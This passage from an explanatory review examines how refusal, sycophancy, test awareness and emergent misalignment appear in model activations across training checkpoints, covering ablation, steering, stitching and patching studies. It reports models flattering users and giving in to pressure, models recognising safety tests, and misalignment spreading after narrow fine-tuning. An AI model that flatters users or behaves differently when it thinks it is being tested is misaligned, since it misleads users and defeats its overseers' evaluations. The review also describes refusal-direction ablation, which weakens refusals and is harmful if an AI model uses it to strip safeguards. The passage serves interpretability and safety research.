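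In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) used a vector from a fine-tuned variant of the open model gpt-oss-20b to bring out an evil trait that the original model seldom expresses. The original refuses to write the evil examples needed to extract such a vector. A behavior can also continue without its old direction. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited models' weights to suppress a refusal direction. Ordinary fine-tuning then brought back most refusals but restored only about 1% of what the edit had removed. They didn't test whether the old direction still affected the recovered behavior.

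The effect might also come from a small component that the old and new directions share. With a cosine of 0.3, an early vector of length 1 has a component of 0.3 along the final direction and 0.95 perpendicular to it. Steering the later model with this vector at *c* = 0.5 adds 0.15 along the final direction, and the perpendicular 0.48 might do nothing.

Other experiments show that the importance of a shared component varies. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) removed the component common to three empathy directions and rescaled each remainder to its direction's original length. The first remainder kept its whole effect, the second kept 84%, and the third kept 50%. Judging from the lengths before rescaling, the shared component had a cosine of about 0.30 with the first direction and 0.52 with the third. An overlap as small as that of the early persona vectors can therefore be unimportant.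 In *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), however, removing one component from the stronger type of steering vector lowered its success rate by 8 to 22 percentage points.

Steering vectors can have similar effects without sharing a component. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), steering vectors for five traits had overlapping effects on behavior, although no two had a cosine similarity above 0.086. This is possible because later layers can turn quite different changes to the activations into similar outputs.

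The trait itself may also change. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had a language model classify the evil texts behind each vector. Sadism, meaning harm done for pleasure, became more common early in OLMo-3's pretraining and also grew in Apertus. Evasive replies that avoid challenging the user became less common in OLMo-3's sycophantic texts, but not in Apertus's. An early and a late vector could thus raise the same evil score by producing different kinds of evil text.

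### Experiments that would separate these readings

Steering tests whether a direction can produce a behavior, and ablation tests whether the behavior depends on that direction. For a direction *u* of length 1, ablation replaces every activation *h* with *h* − (*u·h*)*u*. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) used both tests on the same direction.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, show why the second test matters. They extracted directions for 11 kinds of refusal, with typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between them. Steering along any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, so steering alone would have made the directions look interchangeable. But when they ablated the direction for safety refusals, the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the time on other kinds of request,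 such as those with missing information.

For persona vectors, the experiments would be to ablate the early direction in the later model, measure its activation without steering, and steer with each part separately. The main readings predict different results:

| Reading | Ablating the old direction | Its natural activation | Shared part alone | Unshared part alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model still uses the whole old direction | Weakens the trait | Rises with the trait | Has part of the effect | Has part of the effect |
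| Only a shared component matters | Weakens the trait slightly | Rises weakly with the trait | Has nearly the full effect | Has little effect |
| The model responds to the old direction but seldom produces it | Leaves the trait unchanged | Doesn't follow the trait | Has little effect | Has most of the effect |

The ablation needs prompts that request evil behavior, because Instruct is rarely evil otherwise. Its effect should be compared with those of ablating a random direction and ablating the model's current direction. At a cosine similarity of 0.3 between the old and current directions, ablating the old one leaves 91% of any difference along the current one. The effect should therefore be small unless the model still uses the part of the old direction that is perpendicular to the current one.

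The shared and unshared parts should be tested at their own lengths, without rescaling. The shared part points along the current direction, so rescaling it to full length would repeat ordinary steering with the current vector. In the example above, the right comparison is between steering by 0.15 along the current direction, by 0.48 along the perpendicular remainder, and by both together.

Coordinate drift could make any of these tests misleading. Researchers can fit a Procrustes map on neutral text and repeat the tests with the mapped vector. If the mapped vector nearly matches the current one and ablating it weakens the trait, the low raw cosine mostly reflected a change of coordinates. To check whether the trait itself changed, they can steer one model with the early and late vectors in turn and classify the kinds of evil or flattery in the output.

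## What has tracking shown about refusal, sycophancy and awareness of being tested?

Developers deliberately shape a model's dispositions mostly after pretraining, through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference training such as DPO, and often a final stage of reinforcement learning. OLMo-3 has one sequence of these stages for its Instruct model and another for its Think model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Most studies of these stages compare the models released at the end of each one.

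### Awareness of being tested

If a model can tell a safety test from ordinary use, its behavior in the test may not predict its behavior elsewhere. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, 2026) looked for this distinction in the activations of six finished models and of both sizes of OLMo-3 at four training stages. They used 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in framing, such as whether the user is a real person or an AI evaluator. They averaged the last-token activations for each framing and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. They then tested the direction by using it to score 100 real user messages and 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark.

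The direction separated the two sources at every stage, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. It separated them better after SFT than in the base model, and the AUROC changed little afterwards. Picking the best layer after seeing the results inflates the AUROC, which was below 0.5 at several layers of the OLMo models. The two sources also differ in topic, style and length. The matched pairs used to build the direction control for those differences, but the direction may still respond to them in the test.

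Heidari and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rate, from 0 to 3, how clearly each response to a MASK prompt showed awareness of a test. They then steered along the direction, with strengths scaled to activation length, and recorded how far the average rating rose:

| Stage | Cosine with base direction (7B / 32B) | Responses rated above 0 (7B / 32B) | Largest steering effect, 7B | Largest steering effect, 32B |
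|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 / 1 | 0.5% / 0.9% | Smallest of the four | Largest of the four |
| SFT | 0.72 / 0.83 | 3.7% / 3.4% | Larger | Smaller |
| DPO | 0.72 / 0.83 | 2.5% / 3.8% | Larger again | About the same |
| Think | 0.72 / 0.83 | 3.2% / 6.1% | About 0.7 | Up again, to about 0.2 |

The abstract describes steering effects that grow at every stage, but this is true only of the 7B model. The 32B sweep covered only layers 22 to 41 of 64, so it may have missed a stronger effect elsewhere.

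The SFT, DPO and Think directions are within 4 degrees of one another, with cosines of at least 0.998. Yet the same push had a growing effect in the smaller model, and its effect in the larger one rose between DPO and Think. Comparing only the directions would miss these changes. A fixed direction can have a changing effect because the effect also depends on what the later layers do with it. The cause could be a new readout, in the sense used earlier. It could also be that Think writes out its reasoning, which may simply give it more room to mention a test.

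Probe scores hardly predicted which responses would mention a test. The rank correlation between probe score and rating stayed below 0.19 at every layer of the six finished models, partly because so few responses got a rating above 0. If 3.2% do, even a probe that ranked all of them first would have a correlation of only √(3 × 0.032 × 0.968) ≈ 0.30. The highest value for the 7B Think model was 0.16, about half of that. But random directions reached 0.12 in the same model, so most of the correlation could come from picking the highest value across many layers.

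The ratings depend on the judge's rubric. A second judge with a looser rubric gave positive scores to 57% to 67% of the post-trained OLMo models' responses, mostly because it counted any reasoning about the assigned role or the instructions as awareness. Still, both judges found more awareness after SFT than before. Bharadwaj and Kirk, whose work Heidari and colleagues cite, found that spoken awareness in OLMo-3 rose at SFT, fell at DPO and rose again with reinforcement learning. The 7B column has the same pattern, but the 32B column has no dip at DPO.

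### How much sycophancy each stage adds

Researchers often blame preference training for sycophancy, because people tend to prefer responses that agree with them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this by running three benchmarks at each stage of three open models. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. The Perez questions describe a user's views and then ask for the model's opinion, so 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT measures flattery and excessive validation in personal advice. Each cell gives the percentage of sycophantic responses at the base, SFT, preference-trained and final checkpoints:

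| Benchmark | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo-3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | 66 / 53 / 48 / 43 | 78 / 61 / 64 / 68 | 59 / 51 / 45 / 46 |
| Perez | 71 / 92 / 92 / 92 | 72 / 80 / 82 / 94 | 72 / 85 / 92 / 94 |
| ELEPHANT | 41 / 77 / 74 / 75 | 53 / 84 / 88 / 87 | 48 / 75 / 74 / 74 |

The SFT checkpoint always scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. This is good evidence that preference training isn't the main source of sycophancy in these models.

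The 92% figure understates the importance of later stages, since it includes whatever the base model already did in SFT's share. Tülu 3's score on the Perez questions rose by 19.9 points from the base model to the preference-trained model, and preference training added 7.2 of those points, or 36%. In OLMo-3, the final reinforcement learning stage added more than half of the total rise on the same questions. On SycEval, all three base models scored higher than their SFT versions, so SFT can't have created that form of sycophancy. SmolLM3 had reached 96% on the Perez questions after midtraining, before SFT. The evidence that SFT creates sycophancy is strongest on ELEPHANT, where scores were 27 to 35 points higher after SFT than in the base model.

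Yang and colleagues then used a steering direction to ask which training data might teach sycophancy. From 450 multiple-choice questions, they took the average difference in activation between the answer that agrees with the user and the one that doesn't. For each training example *x*, they averaged the activations over the response (or over the whole text for pretraining data) and computed

*s*(*x*) = (*ā*(*x*) − *μ*)·*v*

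where *ā*(*x*) is that average, *μ* the mean over all the scored training data and *v* the direction scaled to length 1. SFT and preference data had equal average scores in SmolLM3. Preference data scored somewhat higher in OLMo-3 and lower in Tülu 3. Because SFT used 7 to 43 times as many examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family were SFT datasets, they conclude that most exposure to sycophancy happens there.

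This part of the argument is much weaker. Preference training teaches a model the difference between the chosen and the rejected response, so the average score of its data is the wrong thing to compare. In the study's own measurements, chosen responses scored higher than rejected ones in all three families. It's also doubtful that the scores measure sycophancy. The top dataset for OLMo-3 consists of math word problems about invented people, such as a farmer who weighs his cattle to check a news report. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring texts tend to contain named people and cheerful words, which could mean that the direction detects tone.

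The direction also barely worked for steering OLMo-3 toward sycophancy. Adding it at the layer used for scoring raised sycophancy in open-ended answers by 0.8 points out of 100, compared with 26.5 in SmolLM3 and 20.2 in Tülu 3. Subtracting it did lower sycophancy, by 11 points.

The study's stated limits include its small models and its use of language models as judges. The study also notes that frontier models wrote much of the SFT data. Those models had already been through preference training, so human preferences may have shaped the data indirectly. The directions come only from the base and final checkpoints, so the study tracks the behavior, but not its representation, through the intermediate stages.

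### Which questions a model gives in on

Two models can be equally sycophantic on average but give in on quite different questions. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) measured both average sycophancy and which questions models gave in on, using 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. A lineage is the path from one base model to one released model.

In one of their trials, a narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. Huang and Cai write the assistant's verdict themselves, "wrong" in some trials and "acceptable" in others, so that every checkpoint starts from the same answer. The user then states the opposite opinion, questions the answer or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives its verdict again. For a stated opinion, they define capitulation as

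*S* = ½ Σ [flip(*r*, opposing) − flip(*r*, neutral)]

where the sum runs over the two planted verdicts *r*, and flip is the probability that the model abandons the verdict. The neutral remark matters because weak models change their answers for no reason. At the end of OLMo-3-7B's first pretraining stage, the average flip probability after a neutral remark was 0.46.

Average capitulation rose at different times in different models. In OLMo-3-7B, *S* jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when data containing instructions entered the mix. In Apertus-8B, it stayed at 0.26 or below until SFT raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. *S* typically changed by only 0.11, up or down, between the base and released models. Again, capitulation doesn't seem to originate in preference training.

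Steering began to work earlier in training than these dates. Persona vectors for sycophancy could already steer OLMo-3-7B after about 12 billion tokens, and Apertus-8B well before SFT. The two studies measure different behaviors, since a character flattering someone in a story isn't the same as a model abandoning its verdict. Still, the gap suggests that a model can have a usable direction for sycophancy long before it gives in to much pressure.

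Huang and Cai also measured how far pressure shifted the model's answer to each of 240 questions, and they call this set of values an item map. They then tested how well an earlier checkpoint predicts the released model's map. They first predicted it using only the earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure, then added the earlier checkpoint's map and computed the share of the remaining error that this removed on held-out questions. A value of 0 means the earlier map adds nothing, and 1 means the prediction is perfect.

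Base models predicted little about which questions their final models would give in on, with a median value of 0.03. For Tülu 3 8B, the checkpoint from its own preference stage reached 0.85, while a different model trained from the same base reached only 0.19. For OLMo-3-7B, the SFT checkpoint reached 0.89 for the Think model and 0.53 for the Instruct model, and the DPO checkpoints reached 0.91 and 0.92. Post-training therefore largely determined which questions a model gives in on, even where its average rate of giving in hardly changed. Five OLMo-3 models that skipped SFT and went straight to reinforcement learning were an exception, with base model values from 0.33 to 0.94.

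A checkpoint from a model's own training can help find the questions on which the model is most sensitive to pressure. Huang and Cai picked the fifth of questions on which Tülu 3 70B was most sensitive. Tülu's own DPO checkpoint identified them with 90% precision, compared with 50% for a model trained separately from the same base and 20% by chance.

The map would be expected to change if a model had stopped repeating any answer the user mentions and begun to infer what the user wants to hear. But a changed map doesn't prove this happened, because the same computation with slightly different sensitivities could also produce one. A linear readout of the base model's activations removed a further 7% of the error at 7B and 17% to 18% at 32B, so the activations contain some information about the successor's weak points that the base model's answers don't. However, activations from unrelated models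 also reduced the error a little, and Huang and Cai caution that being able to read information from activations isn't evidence that the model uses it.

### Refusal

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, compared five released stages of OLMo-2-1B. At each stage, he took the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, removed the direction of that difference from the activations, and counted how many of 60 harmful prompts the model still refused.

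The base model seldom refused anything, and removing the refusal direction made almost no difference. From SFT onward, every checkpoint refused nearly all of the prompts, and removing the direction lowered the refusal rate, much more so after DPO and reinforcement learning than after SFT. The direction at each of these checkpoints was closely aligned with the final one and had about the same length.

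Ablation can't show whether the base model already had a usable refusal direction, because a model that hardly ever refuses can't refuse much less. Adding the direction to the base model would test that.

The change after SFT is more interesting because it couldn't be predicted from the behavior or the direction. Refusal at the SFT checkpoint may depend on several signals, and later training may have concentrated it in one. Or the SFT model may have refused by a wider margin, so that removing the same signal changed fewer answers. The refusal rate wouldn't show a difference in margin, because it was near 100% at all four checkpoints, but measuring logits could. Labunets adds that the stages differ in data, objective and optimization, so the comparison can't identify the cause.

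A controlled experiment in the same paper shows that training data can change how much refusal depends on one direction, even among models with similar refusal rates. Labunets trained copies of the finished model to refuse harmless chemistry questions. The refusals all began with the same word for some copies and with up to 16 different words for others. He compared the copies at the point when each first refused at least 60% of the time. Removing the direction had less effect on the copies trained with more varied openings.

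Further fine-tuning can separate these measures even more. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German summaries and science questions in turn. Such training tends to weaken a model's refusals, so they mixed in 500 safety prompts, which they used in two ways. "Exposure" trained the model on written refusals and helpful answers. "Distillation" trained it to match the original model's logits on the same texts.

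After each task, they measured three properties of the refusal direction *r*:

- its length ‖*r*‖, which is the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts
- its cosine with the original model's direction
- the ablation effect, 1 − (refusal rate after removing *r*) / (refusal rate before)

On Mistral, exposure lowered the success rate of harmful requests by an average of 51.1 points relative to the original model, while distillation lowered it by only 5.4. But distillation kept the refusal direction closer to the original, so anyone using the cosine similarity between the original and new directions as a safety check would have chosen the less safe model.

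On Llama, removing the checkpoint's own current direction left most refusals after exposure intact. The computation may have moved or spread out, but the result could also come from how the direction was extracted, which was by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones that merely look dangerous. Exposure makes models refuse such harmless requests more often (by 53.4 points over the original on one Mistral test). If a checkpoint refuses both kinds of request, the difference between them no longer contrasts refusing with complying, and removing it might leave refusal intact. The test also used the same layer throughout, so it would miss a refusal signal that had moved to another layer.

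### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can make it give dangerous answers to unrelated questions. This is called emergent misalignment. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to detect it from activations while training was still running.

Before fine-tuning, they extracted directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (acceptance of human correction), sycophancy and confidence. Every 10 training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts and averaged the activations. The movement along trait *t* by checkpoint *k* is

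Δ*s*(*t*, *k*) = (*h̄*(*k*) − *h̄*(0))·*d*(*t*)

where *h̄*(*k*) is the average activation at checkpoint *k* and *d*(*t*) is the fixed trait direction. For each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a regression then predicted the rate of misaligned answers from the seven movements. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if the measured rate was above 6%.

The monitor had an AUROC of 0.989 on 468 checkpoints from three datasets left out of the calibration. It missed 1.8% of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it flagged the danger no later than the behavioral test did. It also did better than monitors built on random directions, principal components or features from a sparse autoencoder.

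The test set was fairly easy in one respect, because one of the three datasets failed to produce misalignment and hardly moved the activations. A monitor could classify those runs well just by measuring how far training had moved the activations. Nghiem and colleagues found that this distance was the most consistent signal at the end of training. In Llama and Gemma, training on harmless math and training on harmful medical advice moved the activations in the same direction but by different distances.

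The distance a model moves along the main axis isn't enough on its own to show how misaligned it has become. Two Llama runs had moved equally far, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. Their movements on all seven traits, taken together, distinguished them. In a matched comparison on a fourth dataset, benign training also produced substantial movement, but the seven-trait profile still distinguished it from dangerous training.

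The monitor may need recalibration for other kinds of training. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all the weights instead of small LoRA additions, the movement reached its full size within 10 steps, so its size no longer tracked how far the misalignment had developed. High accuracy also doesn't show that the old directions kept their meaning. The regression requires only a regular link between movement and behavior, so it would work just as well if the fine-tuned model no longer used any of the seven directions.

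### Where behavior, direction and causal effect parted

| Comparison | Behavior | Direction | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test awareness, base to SFT (OLMo-3) | Mentioned more often | Turns by 34 to 44 degrees | Larger in 7B, smaller in 32B |
| Test awareness, SFT to Think (OLMo-3) | Little change in 7B, more mentions in 32B | Nearly fixed | Larger in both |
| Refusal, SFT to final (OLMo-2-1B) | Near 100% throughout | Nearly fixed | Larger |
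| Refusal after exposure (Llama-3-8B) | Refuses more | Extracted afresh | Removing it leaves most refusals |
| Emergent misalignment (four models) | More dangerous answers | Fixed axes, along which activations move | Not part of the monitor |

The three measures change most nearly together between the base model and SFT, as in the 7B model's awareness of being tested. They diverge mostly after SFT, when the directions settle but their effects keep changing. Refusal in OLMo-2 is the clearest example, because the test score and the direction both stayed steady and only the ablation showed a change.

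## What happens when layers or activations are exchanged between checkpoints?

The ablation results for OLMo-2 showed that refusal came to depend more on one direction after SFT, but not which part of the network had changed. To locate such a change, researchers can build a hybrid of the two checkpoints and see which one it behaves like. Model stitching does this by joining the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of the other. If a hybrid of the old checkpoint's first 8 layers and the new checkpoint's remaining layers behaves like the old checkpoint, swapping in those 8 layers is enough to restore the old behavior.

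Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 to compare image classifiers. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed it into a general way of measuring whether one network can use another's representations. They place a small map *s* between the two halves and define the stitching penalty at layer *ℓ* as

penalty = min over *s* of *L*(*B*(above *ℓ*) ∘ *s* ∘ *A*(up to *ℓ*)) − *L*(*B*)

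where *L* is the error on some task and ∘ means that one part feeds into the next. Training adjusts only *s* and leaves both networks' weights alone. A penalty of 3 percentage points means that replacing B's lower layers with A's costs 3 points of accuracy. The penalty can also be negative, if A's lower layers serve B better than B's own.

Bansal and colleagues joined the lower layers of an image classifier from epochs 40, 80 and 160 of its training to its upper layers from epoch 80 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The combined network performed better the longer its lower layers had been trained, so the upper layers could use representations from layers trained for twice as long as they had been.

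The map is necessary for separately trained networks, because connecting them directly fails even if they differ only in the order of their neurons. Checkpoints from one run share a starting point, and fine-tuning often changes the weights so little that the upper layers of one checkpoint can use the output of another's lower layers without a map. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) checked this before relying on it. Every direct hybrid of base and SFT checkpoints predicted ordinary text fluently, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 6.0 to 6.7 for Apertus 1.5 8B and 8.2 to 9.4 for OLMo-2-7B.

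### What direct and trained stitches can tell apart

A high penalty in a direct stitch may reflect only drift, such as the rotation described earlier. In that case, B's upper layers are adapted to *Rh* but receive *h*, and a trained map can reduce the penalty to zero by learning *R*.

But a trained map can also succeed for the wrong reasons. Hernandez and colleagues found that late layers of small image classifiers could feed much earlier layers of other classifiers with high accuracy, although those layers should hold quite different information. This made them suspect that a trained map can find a different representation, but their numerical test of this was inconclusive.

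Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found stronger evidence by stitching networks to themselves. A layer should be most similar to itself, but when the maps were trained on the task, this was true only 64% of the time in one type of image classifier and 24% in another. It was true every time when the maps were fitted to reproduce the receiving layer's usual activations. They argue that maps trained on the task produce activations unlike any the upper layers normally receive.

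Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) report an extreme case in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They trained one network on plain colored images and stitched it into another that recognized handwritten digits. They assigned each color to a digit, and the combined network scored 100% even though the images contained no digits. The map connecting the networks only had to translate ten colors into ten activations that the upper layers would classify correctly.

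Fitting the map to activations avoids this problem but can be too strict. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out that such a fit counts errors in every direction, including those that the later layers ignore. Used together, the three kinds of stitch narrow the explanation:

| Direct stitch | Map fitted to B's activations | Map trained on the task | Likely explanation |
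|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | The checkpoints use compatible coordinates at this layer |
| Fails | Works | Works | The coordinates have drifted |
| Fails | Fails | Works | B can manage without something that A lacks, or the trained map is exploiting B |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | A lacks what B needs, holds it in a nonlinear form, or the fitting failed |

As with the fitted maps discussed earlier, no row shows that the layers below the cut compute their result in the same way.

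Stitching at every layer can help detect a component that has moved between layers. Suppose a head in layer 10 writes the user's opinion at the old checkpoint, and a head in layer 14 writes it at the new one. If researchers cut at layer 12 and put the new layers below the old ones, the hybrid contains neither head and the opinion is never written. With the old layers below, it contains both heads and the opinion is written twice. Cuts below layer 10 or above layer 14 cause neither problem. A penalty in one direction only, and only within a band of layers, therefore suggests that a component has moved.

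### Exchanging activations at chosen positions

Stitching locates a change by depth, and activation patching between checkpoints can also locate it within the prompt. Researchers run the donor checkpoint on a prompt and store its residual stream after layer *k*. They then run the recipient on the same prompt, replace its residual stream after layer *k* with the stored values at chosen tokens, and run its remaining layers. Replacing the values at every token is the same as a direct stitch at that layer, so the two methods aren't independent evidence.

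The choice of which token positions to patch matters because a transformer produces its answer at the last token. If a prompt contains a text followed by a question, information about the text can reach the answer only through attention from later tokens. Patching the text's tokens tests whether the checkpoints represent the text differently, while patching the tokens after it tests whether the checkpoints differ in the information those later tokens have received from the text by the patched layer.

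### A judgment that models represent but misread

Laubrock used both methods to test whether post-training changes what a model represents or how it reads out that representation. Six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions classified German texts as written by a human or an AI. The texts were 300 chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries.

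The study scores each text by how much more probable the model finds the answer "AI" than "human", and measures how well these scores separate the two kinds of text:

*d′* = √2 · *z*(AUROC)

Here *z* is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. When both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal spread, *d′* is the number of standard deviations between their averages. The earlier example with an AUROC of 0.92 therefore has a *d′* of 2. A *d′* of zero means the model performs at chance, and a negative value means it ranks human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. Like AUROC, *d′* is unaffected by a general bias toward answering "human".

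Linear probes two thirds of the way up the network separated the texts well, with a median *d′* of 1.35 for chats, 2.66 for news and 3.70 for textbooks. A classifier using only word frequencies did about as well or better, so the information wasn't deep. Yet the models' own answers were mostly near chance, and some were clearly below it. After post-training, Qwen3-8B had a *d′* of −1.01 on the news segments (an AUROC of about 0.24).

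With the same plain prompt for both versions, post-training lowered *d′* by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). A model that started at chance would fall to an AUROC of about 0.41. *d′* fell in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and text type, but it fell with all three prompt wordings that Laubrock tried in only 8. In most conditions the model gave the same answer to nearly every text, so the decline is mainly in the preferences behind the answers.

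OLMo-2 and Apertus have checkpoints from each stage and showed a clear change on the textbook summaries. In both, the drop came during SFT and later stages added almost nothing. Laubrock then exchanged layers and activations between their base and SFT checkpoints, which have 32 layers each:

| Network | Apertus, *d′* | OLMo-2, *d′* |
|---|---|---|
| Base | +0.43 | −0.12 |
| SFT | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Base lower layers, SFT above | +0.59 (8 layers) | −0.01 (16 layers) |
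| SFT lower layers, base above | −0.50 (8 layers) | −0.48 (6 layers) |
| SFT with base activations after the text, layer 16 | +0.41 | +0.04 |
| Base with SFT activations after the text, layer 16 | −0.42 | −0.61 |

Each hybrid behaved like the checkpoint that supplied its lower layers, so SFT changed more than the last steps before the answer. At layer 16, exchanging the activations of the text had almost no effect in either model, while exchanging those after the text transferred the whole difference between the checkpoints. SFT probably changed how the question and the answer cue take up information from the text, starting early in the network.

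The text's representation may have changed too. In Apertus, the text's activations carried roughly a quarter to a half of the difference in layers up to 12, but in OLMo-2 they carried none at any layer. A patch also transfers all the information accumulated in its tokens' activations from lower layers, so the result at layer 16 shows where the difference is at that depth, not where it arose.

The hybrids also warrant caution because each half receives activations it was not trained on. Apertus with 8 SFT layers below base layers scored −0.50, which is 0.46 below the lower-scoring parent. That gap is about as large as the difference between the parents. When Laubrock repeated the stitching on a factual judgment that SFT had barely changed, the hybrids scored close to their parents. But the models were well above chance on that judgment, and small disturbances reorder scores more easily near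 chance.

The finding that the effect lies in the early layers also held only partly on the chat messages. Early base layers were enough to undo most of the effect of SFT, but early SFT layers weren't enough to produce it. In OLMo-2, the decline on textbook summaries depended on the wording of the question. With a paraphrased question, the final model did better than the base model by 0.18. The Apertus result is therefore the more convincing of the two, despite its overshoot.

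Outsiders can't rerun the authorship experiments because the newspaper texts are confidential, the students who wrote the chats haven't been asked for consent to publish them, and the textbook summaries are copyrighted. Laubrock therefore added a judgment on public data, with a script that reruns its main analyses.

### Negated statements, where post-training repaired the answers

The public data consists of 748 pairs of true and false statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true from false perfectly in every base model, which gives the highest *d′* the test allows, 4.54. The models' answers had the following *d′*:

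| Model | Base | SFT | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo-3-7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | not released | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | not released | 4.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.54 | not released | 4.54 |

Post-training corrected the answers in four models. The two Gemma base models seldom answered "True" or "False", so their low scores are less informative.

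In the base versions of OLMo-2 and Apertus, a probe trained on statements without "not" ranked false negated statements above true ones. It seemed to track whether the city and the country belong together and ignore the negation, which may explain the earlier failure. After SFT, it ranked the negated statements correctly.

Stitching layers from the two checkpoints together showed that the repair was mainly in layers 9 to 16. Apertus still answered perfectly when its first 8 layers came from the base checkpoint and the rest from the SFT checkpoint. With 12 base layers, its *d′* fell to 1.33, and with 16 the repair was gone.

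Patching shows that "misread" doesn't describe every case. In OLMo-2, copying only the statement's activations at layer 12 from the SFT checkpoint into the base model produced 82% of the repair. The base model's upper layers processed these activations, so they could already handle a negated statement, and SFT must have changed how the model represents one. The effect was nearly as large, at 75%, when the statement came before the question, so it didn't depend on the model processing the question first. In Apertus, copying the statement's activations produced at most 23% of the repair, while copying those after the statement produced 96% by layer 10.

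Patching in only one direction can mislead. In Gemma 3 4B, patching the post-trained model's statement activations into the base model reproduced at most 19% of the repair, but patching in the opposite direction removed nearly all of it. Perhaps the repair needs both a new representation and a new way of reading it, or the old activations disrupted the newer model.

### Changing the readout with 2,000 labels

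The training data may explain why SFT helped one judgment and harmed the other. Laubrock searched OLMo-2's SFT data and found 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false, but none to judge whether a human or an AI wrote a text. This is only a correlation, so Laubrock also ran an experiment.

Each run fine-tuned the OLMo-2 base model on the same 20,000 conversations. Some runs added about 2,000 authorship judgments of German news articles, with either correct or random labels. Another added the same articles with a question about their topic. The resulting *d′*, averaged over three random seeds, was:

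| Test texts | Nothing added | Correct labels | Random labels | Topic question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out news | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the models' answers on news and textbooks but pushed those on chats below chance, probably because the features of AI-written news don't mark AI-written chats. A probe fitted to news in the original base model also ranked the chats the wrong way round. Its scores predicted how the models trained on correct labels would answer each chat (rank correlation 0.68, against 0.04 for models trained on random labels). Word-based classifiers trained on the same news predicted the answers less well. The models had apparently learned to use a signal that the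 base model already represented, and they kept using it on chats, where it led to wrong answers.

Probes at the text's tokens transferred between the base and fine-tuned models almost without loss, while probes at the last token transferred much worse. A changed readout should produce this pattern, and in this experiment the cause is known. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary SFT lowers authorship sensitivity in the same way, because the runs with nothing added did not reproduce the drop seen in the official SFT checkpoint. That checkpoint was trained on about 940,000 conversations with all weights updated, while these runs used LoRA.

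### Other exchanges and what they move

Patching one layer leaves the recipient's own activations in place below it. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) exchanged a token's influence at every layer at once. They copied the key-value cache between original and fine-tuned versions of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. This cache stores the information available to later tokens from earlier ones through attention.

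Copying the fine-tuned model's cache into the original largely transferred habits such as answering in German or refusing harmless requests. Misalignment and sycophancy also transferred to a substantial degree. Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original never did on its own, but it did 4.8% of the time when given the fine-tuned model's cache for both prompt and answer. New skills, such as extracting data in a fixed format, mostly did not transfer. The original model could apparently already express the habits, misalignment and sycophancy, and the fine-tuned activations triggered them.

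Much of the effect came from a few tokens that were the same in every training example, such as the system prompt and the markers between turns. Laubrock's prompts had no such markers, but the change was still mostly outside the text being judged. Loos and Eberle used LoRA for their main experiments. The models relied less on the cache with full fine-tuning or higher learning rates, so the result may not hold for ordinary post-training.

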